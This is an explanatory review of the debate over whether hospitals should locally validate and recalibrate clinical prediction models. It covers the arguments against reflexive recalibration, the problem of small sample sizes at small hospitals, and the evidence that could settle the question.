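In *Calibration*, Van Calster and colleagues advise researchers to consider updating a model whenever they find it poorly calibrated. They would update the intercept first, and refit the model if the sample is large. In a later paper, Van Calster and colleagues recommend validating a model locally before a hospital starts using it, then monitoring it and updating it further. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* advises quickly checking whether the model needs adapting, and notes that changing its baseline risk is often enough.

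In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that success in a few outside data sets can't show that a model will work everywhere, especially if its predictors reflect how a hospital operates. They would be suspicious of a hospital readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They want every hospital to test a model on its own past records, then run it in "silent mode", in which the model makes predictions but doctors don't act on them. The hospital would use these data to adjust the model and would repeat the validation regularly.

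Swaminathan and colleagues object to what they call reflexive recalibration, which means adjusting a miscalibrated model without considering why it is miscalibrated. Their main example is a model, X, built at hospital A to predict whether cancer will return after surgery. Researchers at hospital B find it miscalibrated and recalibrate it, producing model X*. The miscalibration arose because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently. Whether X or X* is better for other hospitals therefore depends on how their pathologists assess tumours.

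| Pathology practice | Better model |
|---|---|
| Hospital A's approach is typical and B's is unusual | X in most places |
| Hospital B's approach is typical and A's is unusual | X* in most places |
| Both approaches are common | X or X*, depending on the hospital's approach |
| There are three common approaches | X, X* or a third model, depending on the hospital's approach |
| Hospital B is about to adopt A's approach | X, even at hospital B |

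Much of this argument is about using X* elsewhere. X* remains the better model for hospital B's patients as long as the hospital keeps its own approach, and those are the patients for whom Van Calster and colleagues recommend updating. The objection is stronger if hospital B is about to change its practice, because recalibration would then harm its own patients.

The same problem could arise in Innsbruck. Refitting gave chest pain a coefficient that suits the way doctors there recorded it. If they began to apply the three criteria for typical pain, the refitted model would give typical pain too little weight, and the original coefficient might be better.

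Recalibration can also harm local patients when the recorded outcomes are misleading. If a hospital misses half of its patients' heart attacks, a new intercept will roughly halve the predicted risks, even though the original predictions were correct. Effective treatment causes a similar problem. Suppose doctors treat patients with a predicted risk of 20%, and treatment halves that risk. The hospital then observes a risk of 10% and recalibrates. If doctors take the new figure to mean that these patients don't need treatment, the risk will go back up to 20%. Silent mode avoids this at first, because the predictions don't influence treatment, but later rounds of validation don't have that protection.

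Swaminathan and colleagues also raise a concern about recalibrating models for ethnic groups. Researchers recalibrated the Framingham heart disease model for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women by substituting each group's average risk factors and incidence, but they did not discuss why the model had failed. Changing the intercept for one group is equivalent to adding a coefficient for race, which many researchers reject unless there is a strong causal reason for it.

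### Small hospitals

The other main objection is practical. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and Swaminathan and colleagues argue that validating a sepsis model in each one would take too much time and money. *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies* (Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2005) also recommends the minimum mentioned earlier, 100 patients with the outcome. Suppose a five-bed unit is always full, patients stay four days on average and 10% develop sepsis. It would treat about 456 patients a year, 46 of them with sepsis, so it would need more than two years to reach 100 cases. By then its patients or treatments might have changed.

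*External validation of prognostic models predicting pre-eclampsia* concludes that local recalibration would probably improve models of this dangerous pregnancy complication, but that collecting the necessary data may not be practical.

What counts as local is also unclear. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that patients in London may differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris. They would rather identify causes of miscalibration that apply in many places. In their example of the prostate cancer model, men diagnosed in ordinary practice usually have some reason for seeing a doctor, so their cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found by screening. The model is therefore likely to underestimate the chance of indolent cancer in any screening programme.

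Knowing the cause of the error reveals its direction but not its size. Calculating the correction of 2.58 required outcomes from a screening study, and another programme might need a different number.

Small hospitals could also combine their own data with data from elsewhere. At the 25 European sites where Feger and colleagues tested chest pain models, the correct intercept typically differed from the average by about 0.37. An intercept estimated from 60 patients, the usual number per site, has a standard error of about 0.3. Recalibrating each site separately would therefore lower the typical error only slightly, from about 0.37 to 0.3. Moving each site's intercept about 60% of the way from the average to the local estimate would lower it to about 0.23.

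### Evidence that could settle the dispute

No one appears to have published a reply to Swaminathan and colleagues, and the two sides overlap. Nigam Shah co-wrote both their paper against reflexive recalibration and the paper by Youssef and colleagues. Andrew Vickers also co-wrote the Swaminathan paper, and he belongs to the group on whose behalf Van Calster and colleagues wrote *Calibration*. Swaminathan and colleagues also accept that recalibration is often right once researchers have looked for the cause, and that even a partial explanation can help.

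In *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings* (2012), Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues combined clinical knowledge with statistical updating. They used clinical knowledge to decide how to update a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, with data from 1,847 patients. They redefined one predictor, re-estimated the coefficient of another and added a new one. A purely statistical update might have changed only the intercept.

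Some evidence suggests that unnecessary recalibration does little harm. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* tested several updating methods in different regions and periods. Recalibration generally did not worsen performance, even in North East England, where the model may not have needed it. This doesn't answer the objection about pathology, because the study measured performance against recorded outcomes. If those records were misleading, recalibration would still have appeared to work.

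A better test of local recalibration would follow hospitals over time. If the intercept a hospital estimates in one year also fits its patients in the next, recalibration is useful even when nobody knows why the hospital needs a different intercept. If the intercept changes unpredictably from year to year, the correction will be out of date when the hospital applies it to new patients.

Researchers could compare many hospitals to test whether a model can be corrected without local outcome data. They would record how each hospital refers patients, defines outcomes and examines tissue samples, then check how well these differences predict the model's intercept at a hospital left out of the analysis. If the differences predict it well, a small hospital could choose the right version of the model without collecting outcomes. If most of the variation remains unexplained, the hospital will need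 local data.

The most direct evidence on whether to diagnose a model's failure before updating it would come from comparing both strategies on later patients, with carefully checked outcomes. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) used part of this design for survival after lung transplants in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*. They compared never updating with four ways of updating: closed testing, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and refitting, each repeated at intervals from three months to two years. None of the five included finding out why the model had failed before deciding what to change.
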